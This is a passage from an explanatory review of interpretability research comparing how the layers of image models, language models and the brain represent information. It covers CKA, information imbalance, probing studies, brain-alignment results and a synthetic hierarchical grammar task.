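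1. For each pair of images, multiply the layer's two lists of activations entry by entry and add up the products. The results form a table in which similar images have high values.
2. Shift the values so that every row and column averages zero.
3. Do the same for the other layer.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add them up. This sum is the overlap.

CKA = overlap of the two tables ÷ √(overlap of the first with itself × overlap of the second with itself)

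Suppose there are four photographs: a dog on grass, a dog on a road, a car on grass and a car on a road. One layer has a single neuron, which gives 1 for dogs and −1 for cars. Its CKA with some other possible layers would be:

| Neurons in the other layer | CKA |
|---|---|
| Dog or car, at twice the strength | 1 |
| Grass or road | 0 |
| Both neurons, equally strong | 0.71 |
| Both neurons, with grass or road at 0.3 of the strength | 0.996 |

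The last row shows a weakness of the measure. A layer can add a new feature and still score close to 1 with the layer before it if the new feature is weak compared with what is already there.

In the ResNets, CKA was high within groups of neighbouring layers and much lower between early and late ones, while in the ViTs it was high between almost all layers. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, so the ViT needed a smaller share of its layers to reach a similar arrangement of the images. The last third of the ViT had no close match in the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues think these layers mainly work on the class token, which a ResNet doesn't have.

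Wide attention explains part of the difference between the early layers of ViTs and ResNets. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads in a ViT's first layer by how far across the image they attend. The farther a group attended, the less its output resembled that of a ResNet's early layers.

The residual stream explains more of the similarity between layers in a ViT. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs with the skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward unchanged, removed from one block. The layers before that block then had very little similarity to the layers after it. ResNets also have skip connections, but the vector carried forward is much larger relative to what each layer adds in a ViT than in a ResNet.

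Attention may not be necessary for this pattern. MLP-Mixer, an image network that uses MLPs instead of attention to combine patches, resembled the ViTs more than the ResNets. Mixers and ViTs keep the same grid of patches from start to finish, while a ResNet shrinks its grid in stages, and this difference could matter more than attention.

The amount of training data also had a large effect. When the bigger ViTs were trained only on ImageNet, their lowest layers did not develop heads that focus on nearby patches. Probes on their middle layers were about 30 points less accurate than probes on the same models trained with JFT-300M. The result of comparing a ResNet with a ViT can therefore depend on how many images they were trained on.

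Still, both kinds of classifier represent simple features in earlier layers and objects in later ones, as the concept counts for ViTs also showed. The architecture affects how evenly this change is spread across the layers much more than it affects the order.

### Predicting pixels instead of categories

An image model can also have a language model's architecture and objective. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on small, unlabeled ImageNet pictures. They unrolled each picture into a sequence of pixels, and the model learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it. The model's design did not indicate which pixels were above or below each other.

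The model, image GPT (iGPT), was useful for classifying images as well as generating them. A linear probe on its activations classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with 96.3% accuracy. OpenAI's *Image GPT* reports 95.3% for the best competing method, SimCLR, which was designed to learn image features without labels.

The best features for such probes were often in the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues suggested that the model works in two phases. In the first, each position gathers information from its surroundings to build a more global representation of the image. In the second, the model uses this representation to predict the next pixel. Their suggestion closely resembles the four-stage account of language models, which came four years later.

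*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares iGPT with three other image models, including ConvNeXt, a modern CNN.

| Model | Architecture | Weights | Trained to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 304 million | Name the object |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 350 million | Name the object |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 1.1 billion | Give matching outputs for altered copies of an image |
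| iGPT | Transformer | 1.4 billion | Predict the next pixel |

To compare layers, they used a measure called information imbalance. For each image, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A, the image with the most similar activations. They then looked up how close the same neighbour was in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest:

information imbalance from A to B = 2 × average rank in B ÷ number of images

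With 10,000 images, an average rank of 1,000 gives an imbalance of 0.2. If neighbours in A are scattered at random in B, the average rank is about 5,000 and the imbalance is 1. Values near 0 mean that neighbours in A are also neighbours in B.

Unlike CKA, the measure depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose layer A represents both the breed of a dog and the background, and layer B represents only the breed. Neighbours in A share a breed, so they are also close in B, but neighbours in B may have different backgrounds, so they can be far apart in A. The imbalance is therefore low from A to B and higher from B to A, which indicates that A contains more information.

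In most cases, layers at similar relative depths were the most alike, even between different models. The exception was iGPT, whose layers all arranged images in nearly the same way, most like the early layers of the other models. The late layers of DINOv2 predicted the late layers of the other models better than those layers predicted DINOv2's, so DINOv2's late layers seem to hold information that the others lack.

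Mahaut and Baroni then tested what kind of information this might be. They measured three simple properties of 2,000 photographs: how many edges each contains, how warm its colours are and how rough its texture is. For each property they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images, which made nine categories. They then checked how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared a category with it. By chance, 15.2% of the neighbours would. This is more than one in nine because an image can belong to several categories, such as both warm and smooth.

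In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of neighbours shared a category. The later layers differed:

| Model | Grouping by simple properties | Grouping by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Falls with depth | Rises with depth |
| ConvNeXt | Falls with depth | Rises with depth |
| DINOv2 | Stays high | Rises with depth |
| iGPT | Rises to 51% in the middle, then falls slightly | Low throughout, highest in the middle |

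The right-hand column is based on photographs that several people had named. Mahaut and Baroni divided the number of names an image shared with its neighbours by the total number given to either. The neighbours of one dog photograph illustrate the result. In the early layers, they were mostly pictures with green backgrounds. In the late layers of the two classifiers and DINOv2, they were dogs, often of the same breed. In the late layer of iGPT, they had no clear theme.

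The pattern across layers is more closely related to the training objective than to the architecture. ViT and ConvNeXt have different architectures, but both are trained to classify images and they show similar patterns. ViT and iGPT are both transformers, but only ViT's final layers group images by meaning. iGPT is trained to predict pixels, so its final layers have to retain details that a classifier can discard, such as the colour of grass.

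The evidence for a peak in the middle of iGPT is weaker than it appears in the table. Mahaut and Baroni measured grouping by meaning at only three depths, using 50 images and their neighbours. Probes at every layer do support a middle peak. On three other photo datasets, their accuracy declined from about halfway through iGPT but kept improving through the other models. But iGPT is more than four times the size of ViT, and it is the only pixel predictor in the comparison.

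ConvNeXt changed erratically from layer to layer. A probe for pizza could be perfectly accurate at one layer and 50% accurate a little later. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution might be responsible, since each of its features combines only nearby inputs. In their appendix, however, ConvNeXt models trained without labels changed much more smoothly, though not as smoothly as most transformers. At least some of the irregularity must therefore come from the objective or the training data rather than from convolution.

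### When middle layers do better than the last

In language models, the layer with the most useful features is usually not the last. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations from every layer of several models for 32 text tasks, such as sorting questions by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer, often one near the middle, did better than the final one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model.

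To find out why, they measured how compressed each layer is. They took the vectors of all the tokens in a text, found the independent directions that these vectors occupy, and calculated the share, p, of the total squared length in each direction:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy is 2 bits if four directions have equal shares, and 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Low entropy means most of the variation among tokens is concentrated in a few directions.

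Entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, which predicts the next token, but stayed high in BERT, which fills in missing words. Skean and colleagues also tested five vision transformers. In the four trained to name objects, fill in hidden patches or match altered copies of an image, probes for ImageNet categories improved up to the final layers. The fifth, AIM, was trained to predict image patches in order. Its entropy dipped in the middle layers, as Pythia's did, and its probe accuracy also peaked there.

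Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the type of data, is the main cause of the dip. In next-step, or autoregressive, prediction, the model produces each part of a sequence from the parts before it. AIM is a good test of their idea because it shares this objective with Pythia and its type of data with the other four vision models.

Skean and colleagues' own results complicate this conclusion in three ways. First, Mamba is a language model that also predicts the next token but uses a running memory instead of attention. Its entropy was much flatter across the layers than Pythia's, so next-token prediction does not always produce a strong dip. Second, BERT had no strong dip but still did better on the text tasks at an intermediate layer, so a model can have its best features before the last layer without autoregression or heavy compression. Third, when the researchers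 measured entropy inside each layer of a transformer, it dropped markedly after the additions to the residual stream, while the separate outputs of attention and the MLP showed only mild compression.

The drop occurs in the language model's middle layers, where one token often has a very large vector, and that vector could also be the cause. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, 99 with vectors of length 1 and one with a vector of length 100. That one token accounts for 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,099, or 99%, so the entropy would be very low. A drop therefore need not mean that the model has condensed the meaning of the text.

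AIM is also a single model, but *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) adds iGPT and a video model called Toto to the list of next-step predictors whose intermediate layers do well on other tasks. It also cites networks trained to colour black-and-white photographs, whose middle layers are better than the last for classification. Colouring a photograph does not require predicting anything in sequence, but as with iGPT, the output consists of pixel values, which are far removed from the name of an object.

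### Best layers in a model that matches pictures with captions

If distance from the output is what matters, a model's last layers should do well on tasks close to its training and badly on others, even if the model never predicts pixels or tokens. Perception Encoder, a 50-layer vision transformer from Meta, is one such model. It learned by contrastive training on billions of captioned images to give each image a vector similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions.

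Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, tested its layers on many tasks. The table shows three that depend on where things are in the picture:

| Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer | Best layer after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an object through a video | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 | 50 |
| Judging distance (error, lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 | 46 |
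| Outlining objects | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 49 |

No single layer was best for everything. Bolya and colleagues traced the peak at layer 32 to a sudden change in attention. Up to that layer, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings. From layer 33, a few background patches become what they call global tokens, which all the other patches attend to. This helps summarise the picture but blurs the exact positions needed to follow an object.

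They also trained the encoder further with a language model attached to different layers. On questions about charts and documents, the version attached to layer 47 scored 65.9 and the one attached to layer 50 scored 56.6. On captioning, layer 50 was slightly ahead, by 116.7 to 115.7. This would be expected if the last layers specialise in the training objective, because captioning is much closer to the original training than reading a chart is.

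Performance across layers differed in other models. AIMv2, which Bolya and colleagues describe as trained for captioning, tracked objects best at layer 13 of 24, where it scored 54.7, compared with 29.3 at the last layer. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, kept most of its ability to track and outline objects up to the last layer, but its middle layers were best for questions about text in images. A claim that a model's last layer is its best, like the one Skean and colleagues make about DINOv2, therefore applies only to a particular task.

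The further training in the table's last column is the best causal evidence in this group of studies, because it changes the objective of an existing network. Bolya and colleagues trained the last layer to reproduce what layer 41 had originally represented and to follow the outlines of objects found by another model. The best layers for all three tasks moved to or near the end. After a separate round of training with a language model, the last layer became the best for every category of language task, including finding an object from a description, a task absent from the new training data. The middle layers already had this ability, and the new objective made it available at the output.

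The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the training objective, because the new training also used different data, and for the language version Bolya and colleagues discarded the last three layers. But the architecture and starting weights were otherwise the same, so the models are much more closely matched than any pair trained separately.

### Vision models that read

All these image models processed mainly photographs, but a vision model can process a picture of the word "horse" in the same way as a picture of a horse. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) used pictures of text to compare three training objectives in vision transformers with about a billion weights each, trained on the same data. CLIP, the only one trained with captions, had learned to match them with pictures. DINO had learned to match altered copies of a picture, and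 MAE had learned to fill in hidden patches.

The researchers trained probes for three levels of information about printed words: surface (letters and length), grammar (part of speech) and meaning (for example, whether a word names an animal or a tool). Since the tasks have different numbers of possible answers, they adjusted each score for chance:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

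With four possible answers, chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 70% becomes (70 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 0.6. For some tasks they also subtracted the score of a probe on blank rectangles as wide as the words, because it is easy to see that a word is long without reading it.

In CLIP, surface information appeared early, grammar peaked at intermediate depths, and meaning was clearest about 90% of the way through the network. DINO and MAE had strong surface information, weak grammar and almost no sign of meaning. With architecture and data held fixed, only CLIP's training objective clearly produced the order seen in BERT.

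In a second test, Karki and colleagues examined whether an animal's printed name and its photograph share a representation. They trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on printed names, then did the reverse. In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply starting at 40% of the network's depth, and recognition of words starting at 60%. The classifier began to transfer between the two only after 90%. In DINO and MAE it hardly transferred at any layer, even though both models recognised photographs and words well separately.

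Karki and colleagues compared each photograph with the right word and with an unrelated word that differed by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In CLIP's early and middle layers, both words were about equally similar to the photograph. Near the end of the network, the right word was more similar, which suggests that the late layers were not just matching spellings.

In an autoregressive language model, the most abstract features are in the middle layers. CLIP can also process text, but its output is a summary of meaning, and its features for meaning are strongest near the last layer. Processing text is therefore not enough to put these features in the middle. However, these tests mostly used isolated words, and recognising "horse" is a small part of what a language model does with a sentence.

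Model size and training data also mattered. Karki and colleagues also tested larger DINO models and found that increasing the size from 300 million to 2 billion weights, on the same images, mainly improved surface information. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on four times as many images and without captions, developed a clearer order from surface to meaning and some transfer between words and photographs. Enough scale can therefore partly make up for a less suitable objective. Selecting training images that contain more text helped too, but less.

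Another comparison keeps the architecture and objective the same and changes the data. PIXEL is a vision transformer that learned to fill in hidden patches in pictures of text. ViT-MAE learned to do the same with photographs. According to Karki and colleagues' summary of *Pixology* (2024), PIXEL moves from surface features to meaning as depth increases, but ViT-MAE does not. PIXEL's visual ability was weaker, however. After further training on the photographs of CIFAR-100, it classified 52% correctly, compared with 83% for ViT-MAE. So the data can determine whether a model develops linguistic features at all.

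PIXEL also kept more surface information in its later layers than ViT-MAE did. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes a newer family of such models. Probes for surface properties stopped improving at layer 3 or 4 in versions with 12 layers, but improved until layer 9 in a version with 24. The larger model used more layers for visual processing, though a broadly similar share of its depth, before linguistic features became dominant.

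### Does the objective matter more than the type of data?

The training objective probably determines where a model's most abstract features are. Image models that output pixels or patches tend to have these features in the middle layers, as language models do, while image models that output a category or a summary tend to have them in late layers. Retraining Perception Encoder moved its best layers even though the kind of input stayed the same. These results would be hard to explain by a general difference between pictures and words.

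The narrower claim, that autoregression is why the best layers come before the end, has much less support. BERT, Perception Encoder and networks that colour in photographs show the same pattern on many tasks without it. How closely a network's output relates to the property being tested explains more of the cases. It also explains why image classifiers look so orderly. Researchers usually test them on object categories, which is what they learned to output, so the last layer does best.

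Researchers have examined the layers of only a handful of autoregressive image and video models, and none of these models has a counterpart that differs only in its objective. They also differ from the models they are compared with in size, training images and resolution. These differences matter because training data alone can change the middle layers substantially, as Raghu and colleagues found, and Karki and colleagues found the same for data and scale together.

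Predicting the next element is also a somewhat different objective for pictures than for text. The next pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a model can often predict it by continuing a patch of green, whereas the next word often depends on what the whole passage means. This may be why iGPT groups images by meaning only weakly, even at its best layer, while the middle layers of language models are good at tasks that depend on meaning. The type of data can affect how much abstraction an objective requires, even if the objective largely determines the depth at which abstraction peaks.

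A direct test would train four transformers with the same architecture and size on matched amounts of data, two on images and two on text. In each pair, one would learn to predict the next element and the other to name a category. None of these studies did that.

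## Matching layers between image models, language models and brains

Researchers can also compare image and language models directly by giving them the same content in two forms, such as a photograph and its caption. If a layer in each model distinguishes the same things, the two layers may have reached a similar level of abstraction, even if they are at different depths. Researchers can compare both models with recordings of brain activity as well.

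### Photographs and their captions

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, used 1,000 photographs with captions written by people. They gave the photographs to vision transformers trained only on images, and the captions to language models trained only on text. For every pair of layers, they then fitted a linear map W that predicts one layer's activations, Y, from the other's, X:

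choose W to minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, W could fit the training examples perfectly without capturing any general relationship, because a layer can have more entries than there are photographs. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations for photographs not used in the fitting.

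The vision and language models matched best in their middle-to-late layers. Early language layers could predict late vision layers, but early vision layers predicted no language layer well.

A high score means that a weighted sum of one layer's activations can recover much of what the other represents, though the two networks may have computed it in different ways. An image model might detect a dog by combining fur, ears and a snout, while a language model looks up the word "dog". If each ends up with a number that is high for dogs and low for everything else, the linear map between those numbers will be perfect. He and colleagues also caution that similarity does not prove shared processing. As with a probe, a good match doesn't show that either model uses the matched features.

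Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, used a more restrictive comparison. After reducing two models' activations to the same number of dimensions and equalising the spread in each, they allowed only a rotation or reflection to line them up. They then compared the direction from item i to item j in models a and b:

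similarity = cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

Suppose an image model places a dog at (1, 1) and a boat at (4, 5), and a language model places their captions at (2, 0) and (5, 4). The positions differ, but the step from dog to boat is (3, 4) in both models, so the similarity is 1.

Across 25 vision transformers and 19 language models, the average similarity between an image model and a language model was 0.31. It was near zero for untrained models. The layers that matched depended on which kinds of model were compared:

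| Models compared | Layers that match best |
|---|---|
| Two image models | Layers at similar depths |
| Two language models | Most pairs, especially middle and deep layers |
| An image model and a language model | Nearly every language layer with the deep vision layers |

This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that early language layers have more in common with late vision layers than with early vision layers. The one difference is that when He and colleagues predicted language from vision, deep vision layers predicted later language layers better than early ones. This may be because early language layers still hold the exact wording of the caption, which nobody could work out from the photograph.

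The asymmetry probably comes from the inputs. The token "dog" stands for dogs in general, and its input vector is the same whether the dog in the photograph is black or white, near or far away. No pixel stands for a dog, so an image model needs many layers to find what photographs of dogs have in common. The person who wrote the caption had already recognized the dog and chosen which things in the scene to name.

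Karki and colleagues' tests with printed words provide some support for this explanation. The words entered CLIP as pixels, which gave them no early advantage, and CLIP matched them with the photographs only near its last layers.

The method may exaggerate the difference, though. For captions, He and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens, so even the first layer gives something like a list of the caption's words. For photographs, they used the class token, which starts out the same for every image and gets its information about the image from the patches. An early class token may therefore be a poor summary of what the early layers represent. Shang and colleagues averaged over the patches in some of their image models, which reduces this problem.

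He and colleagues also altered the photographs and captions to find out what the models share. In their main set of models, removing the colour from the photographs or tilting them by 15 degrees did not notably weaken the match, but removing the objects or the background did. They conclude that the models share meaning rather than appearance. But shuffling the words of a caption weakened the match only when they predicted language from vision. A shuffled caption still predicted the vision layers about as well as the original, so the match may largely reflect which things are present rather than how they are related. In three other families of language models, shuffling weakened the match in both directions, so word order probably contributes something.

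Researchers disagree mainly about how strongly the models match overall, and less about which layers match best. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. Shang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Koepke and colleagues and by Gröger and colleagues, that found weaker evidence for this convergence under more demanding tests.

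### Image tokens inside a language model

In many vision-language models, a small connector turns the vision encoder's output into image tokens for the language model. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only the connector for nine combinations of encoder and language model, so the language models had learned only from text. They could still describe images reasonably well.

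To interpret the image tokens, Krojer and colleagues ran about 3 million short captions through each language model and stored the vectors of their tokens at eight depths. They searched for the stored vectors most similar to each image token. An image token for part of a clock tower, for instance, might be closest to "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five closest words described the image. An average of 68% of image tokens passed this test across these nine models and six existing ones, compared with 24% with the logit lens.

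Image tokens that had just entered the language model were usually closest to text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16 in models with about 30 layers. Image tokens therefore seem to start at a level of abstraction that text reaches only after several layers.

This is consistent with the finding that early vision layers match language poorly, because a complete vision encoder has processed the image before the language model receives it. The comparison is between the end of the vision encoder and the middle of the language model. The connector's training may also contribute, since it rewards any format that helps the language model write captions. The encoder doesn't need to be trained on captions, since the tokens from DINOv2, which was trained only on images, were also interpretable.

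The exact layers are uncertain. Krojer and colleagues stored nothing between layers 8 and 16, so the best match could lie anywhere in that range. In a November 2026 update, they reported that in three of the existing models, a few text vectors were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the image showed. They found a correction that makes the tokens interpretable again, but a vector like this from layer 16 could also make that layer seem to match everything. When Qwen2-7B was combined with the SigLIP encoder, layer 16 was the best match at every depth, which is less convincing than a best match that changes with depth.

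If image tokens start out so abstract, the early layers may not need to change them much. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found that image tokens changed only slightly from one layer to the next in PaliGemma, an 18-layer model. When they replaced the image tokens' vectors in the last three layers with vectors from layers 2 to 4, the predictions hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.20. Doing the same to the text tokens gave a KL divergence of 34. They conclude that the model transforms the image tokens little or not at all.

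But the comparison with text is unfair, because the text tokens include the last one, from which the model makes its prediction, so overwriting it ruins the output directly. Image tokens can affect the output only if later layers attend to them, and hardly any layers remain by that point. When Shanbhag and colleagues overwrote the image tokens in the middle layers, the divergence rose to 0.89. Small changes can also add up across layers. If each layer's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the one before, and the changes are in unrelated directions, the similarity after ten layers is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Image tokens probably do change less than text tokens, which need detokenization, but these tests don't establish that they stay the same.

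### Image networks and the visual cortex

In the brain, visual signals first reach an area called V1, where many neurons respond to edges. They continue through areas including V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to objects. This progression resembles the standard account of CNNs, and the networks' layers seemed to line up with the brain areas. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes results from Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues in which the match shifted clearly from V1 to IT from a network's first layer to its last. Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven found a similar order using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow.

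Later work found that the order depends on the network. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) compared 29 image classifiers with fMRI recordings from three people who had looked at the same photographs. They identified which of five visual areas best predicted each artificial neuron, then calculated the rank correlation between the neurons' layers and those areas' positions in the visual pathway. They also did the reverse, predicting brain activity from the networks, and averaged the two results. A perfect match in order would score 1, but predicting one person's brain activity from another's scored only 0.59.

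| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| Inception-v1 | 70% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% | 0.14 |
| NASNet-Large | 83% | 0.17 |

Across all 29 networks, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.73. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that skip connections are one reason. These connections carry early features into late layers, so many neurons in those layers may match V1 to V3 best. The orderly match is therefore most typical of plain CNNs such as AlexNet.

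All these scores measure whether a brain area and a layer vary together. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, tested whether brain activity could do a layer's job:

1. They showed the same photographs to VGG-16 and to people or monkeys.
2. They fitted a linear map from the activity in one brain area to the activations of one layer.
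3. For a new photograph, they replaced the layer's activations with the translated brain activity and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

Activity from every area tested, including V1, worked best in the late layers. If V1 corresponded to an early layer, its activity should have worked best there. The usual analysis of the monkey recordings did show the familiar order, so the disagreement comes from the test and not the data.

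Both results can be right, because most of the variation in V1 may reflect edges while a small part reflects the type of object. A measure of shared variation mostly detects the edges, whereas the replacement test picks up only information that helps the network reach the right answer. Sexton and Love propose that early areas receive the information about object type back from IT. In the monkey recordings, overall activity in V4 at first predicted later activity in IT, as expected, but for information about the object, the influence ran first from IT to V4. VGG-16 has no backward connections, so it cannot reproduce this feedback.

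One objection is that brain recordings may be too coarse to replace an early layer. The first layers of VGG-16 have millions of activations that record exactly where each edge is, while a late layer needs to represent little more than the type of object. Sexton and Love reply that the network tends to remove added noise rather than amplify it, and that nobody should claim a correspondence without data good enough to test it. The second point is fair, but it shows only that V1's match with early layers is unproven, not that V1 works like a late layer.

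### Language models and brain activity

*Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared both kinds of model with the same fMRI recordings of eight people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision transformers received the photographs, and the language models received captions. The researchers checked whether pairs of photographs that produced similar brain activity also produced similar activations in each layer.

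The early visual areas matched the shallowest vision layers best, and an area towards the side of the brain that responds to people and animals matched the deepest. The language models matched mainly this second area from their first layer, and the match improved a little before levelling off. Across models, the strength of the match at the first layer had a correlation of 0.97 with its later level. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla also attribute the difference to the inputs, because captions are already an abstract description of the scene.

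The middle layers of language models usually best predict brain activity in people listening to or reading language. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies and found support for this pattern. Most of the studies fitted a linear map from a layer's activations to brain activity and tested it on new recordings.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared model layers with brain recordings from three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. In OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model, layer 17 matched the recordings best, and it was also where next-token predictions began to improve sharply. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Cheng and Antonello propose that a model first builds up abstract features of the text and then turns them into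 a prediction, losing some of those features along the way. Some neuroscientists had instead proposed that language models resemble the brain because both learn to predict the next word, in which case the last layer should match best, since it makes the best predictions.

They measured the richness of a layer's features by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions that Cheng's group had earlier found to peak in the middle layers. The number of points within a distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d, where d is the dimension. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore increases the distance by a predictable factor:

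distance to neighbour 2k ÷ distance to neighbour k ≈ 2^(1/d)

The ratio is about 2 for points along a line, 1.41 for points on a flat sheet and 1.07 for points in ten dimensions. Researchers measure the ratio and solve for the intrinsic dimension, d. In most of the models tested, the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension also predicted brain activity best or nearly best.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended the comparison to six language models and three speech models. The language model layer that best matched brain activity was between 40% and 70% of the way through the model. When the researchers used both intrinsic dimension and next-token accuracy to explain the fMRI results, only intrinsic dimension had a clear effect.

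This is good evidence against the idea that a layer matches the brain because it is close to predicting the next token, but weaker evidence against a role for prediction in general. The model developed its middle-layer features by learning to predict text, and the brain could predict upcoming meanings instead of exact words.

A high dimension is also not enough for a good match. When Cheng and colleagues gave each word random features and increased their intrinsic dimension well beyond that of the language models, the correlation with fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04. The best model layers exceeded 0.1. Larger vectors can still help, because they give a linear map more numbers to combine. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones whose vectors were the same size. After the correction,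 the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

### The order of layers and the timing of brain activity

fMRI is too slow to show the order of the steps the brain takes to process a single word. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded activity from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they fitted separate linear maps to predict the activity at 161 moments, from two seconds before the start of each word to two seconds after. They then found when each layer's prediction was most accurate.

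In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, layer 22 of GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best overall. But deeper layers tended to match later activity, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and timing for words the model had predicted correctly. The order was even clearer in two other language areas, including the temporal pole, where the first layer best matched activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer best matched activity about 400 milliseconds after. An area close to the auditory cortex showed no clear order. Llama 2 gave similar results.

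Neighbouring layers have very similar activations, so the 48 layers don't provide 48 independent pieces of evidence. Almost any gradual change across the layers could produce an orderly sequence. For example, early layers might mostly represent the previous word and late layers the current one, with a mixture in between. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by creating artificial layers that blended the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers followed the timing of brain activity more closely than the blends did, so the match depends on something about the intermediate steps, though this doesn't show whether the brain performs the same steps.

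Researchers matched CNN layers to successive areas of the visual cortex, but in this result the language model's layers correspond to successive moments within a single area. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the brain may reuse the same circuits over time. If so, a network that applies the same layers repeatedly could be a better model of the brain than a stack of different layers.

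## Theory and artificial data with a known hierarchy

Researchers have no agreed list of levels in a photograph or a podcast to check a network's layers against. They can instead generate data from a hierarchy they define, or choose a task and prove how many layers it needs.

There is a theoretical reason to expect depth to suit hierarchical data. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, summarise it using functions like this one, which combines eight inputs in pairs and then combines the results in pairs:

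f = h(g₁(e₁(x₁, x₂), e₂(x₃, x₄)), g₂(e₃(x₅, x₆), e₄(x₇, x₈)))

A deep network whose connections follow the same tree only has to approximate seven small functions of two inputs each, so its size grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while a shallow network may have to grow exponentially. This result is about what a network can represent, not whether training will find the solution or how many examples that would take.

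### A grammar small enough to write out

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses an artificial classification task called the Random Hierarchy Model to study how many training examples a network needs. Each class expands into a few high-level symbols, each of these expands into lower-level symbols, and the network receives only the lowest level. Every symbol has several possible expansions, called synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion. The researchers draw the expansion rules at random and then keep them fixed.

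Here is an invented grammar with two classes, two levels and two synonyms per symbol:

| Symbol | Expands into |
|---|---|
| Class X | AB or BA |
| Class Y | AC or CB |
| A | ab or bc |
| B | aa or cb |
| C | ba or cc |

For example, class X can expand to AB, and A and B can then become "bc" and "aa", which gives the string "bcaa". The grammar allows 16 strings, eight in each class. The network isn't given the rules and has to learn to classify strings from labelled examples.

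It could do so by discovering that "ab" and "bc" are interchangeable. Nothing about the letters suggests this, but the number of strings that begin with each pair does:

| First two letters | Strings in class X | Strings in class Y | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 2 | A |
| bc | 2 | 2 | A |
| aa | 2 | 0 | B |
| cb | 2 | 0 | B |
| ba | 0 | 2 | C |
| cc | 0 | 2 | C |

Pairs with the same counts are synonyms. A network that treats synonyms alike turns four letters into two symbols and can then find the class from those symbols.

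In a small training set, chance differences between the counts hide this pattern. Extra levels make it harder to see, because each one adds random choices between the class and the letters. Suppose there are m synonyms per symbol, v symbols per level, L levels and P training examples. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the two kinds of difference as:

true differences ≈ √(mv ÷ m^L)

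chance differences ≈ √(mv × number of classes ÷ P)

The two are equal when P is the number of classes times m^L, and the deep networks they trained needed about that many examples. Each extra level therefore multiplies the requirement by m, while the number of possible inputs grows much faster. With eight classes, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms, the formulas give:

| Levels | Symbols in the input | Examples needed | Possible inputs |
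|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

For two-layer networks, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

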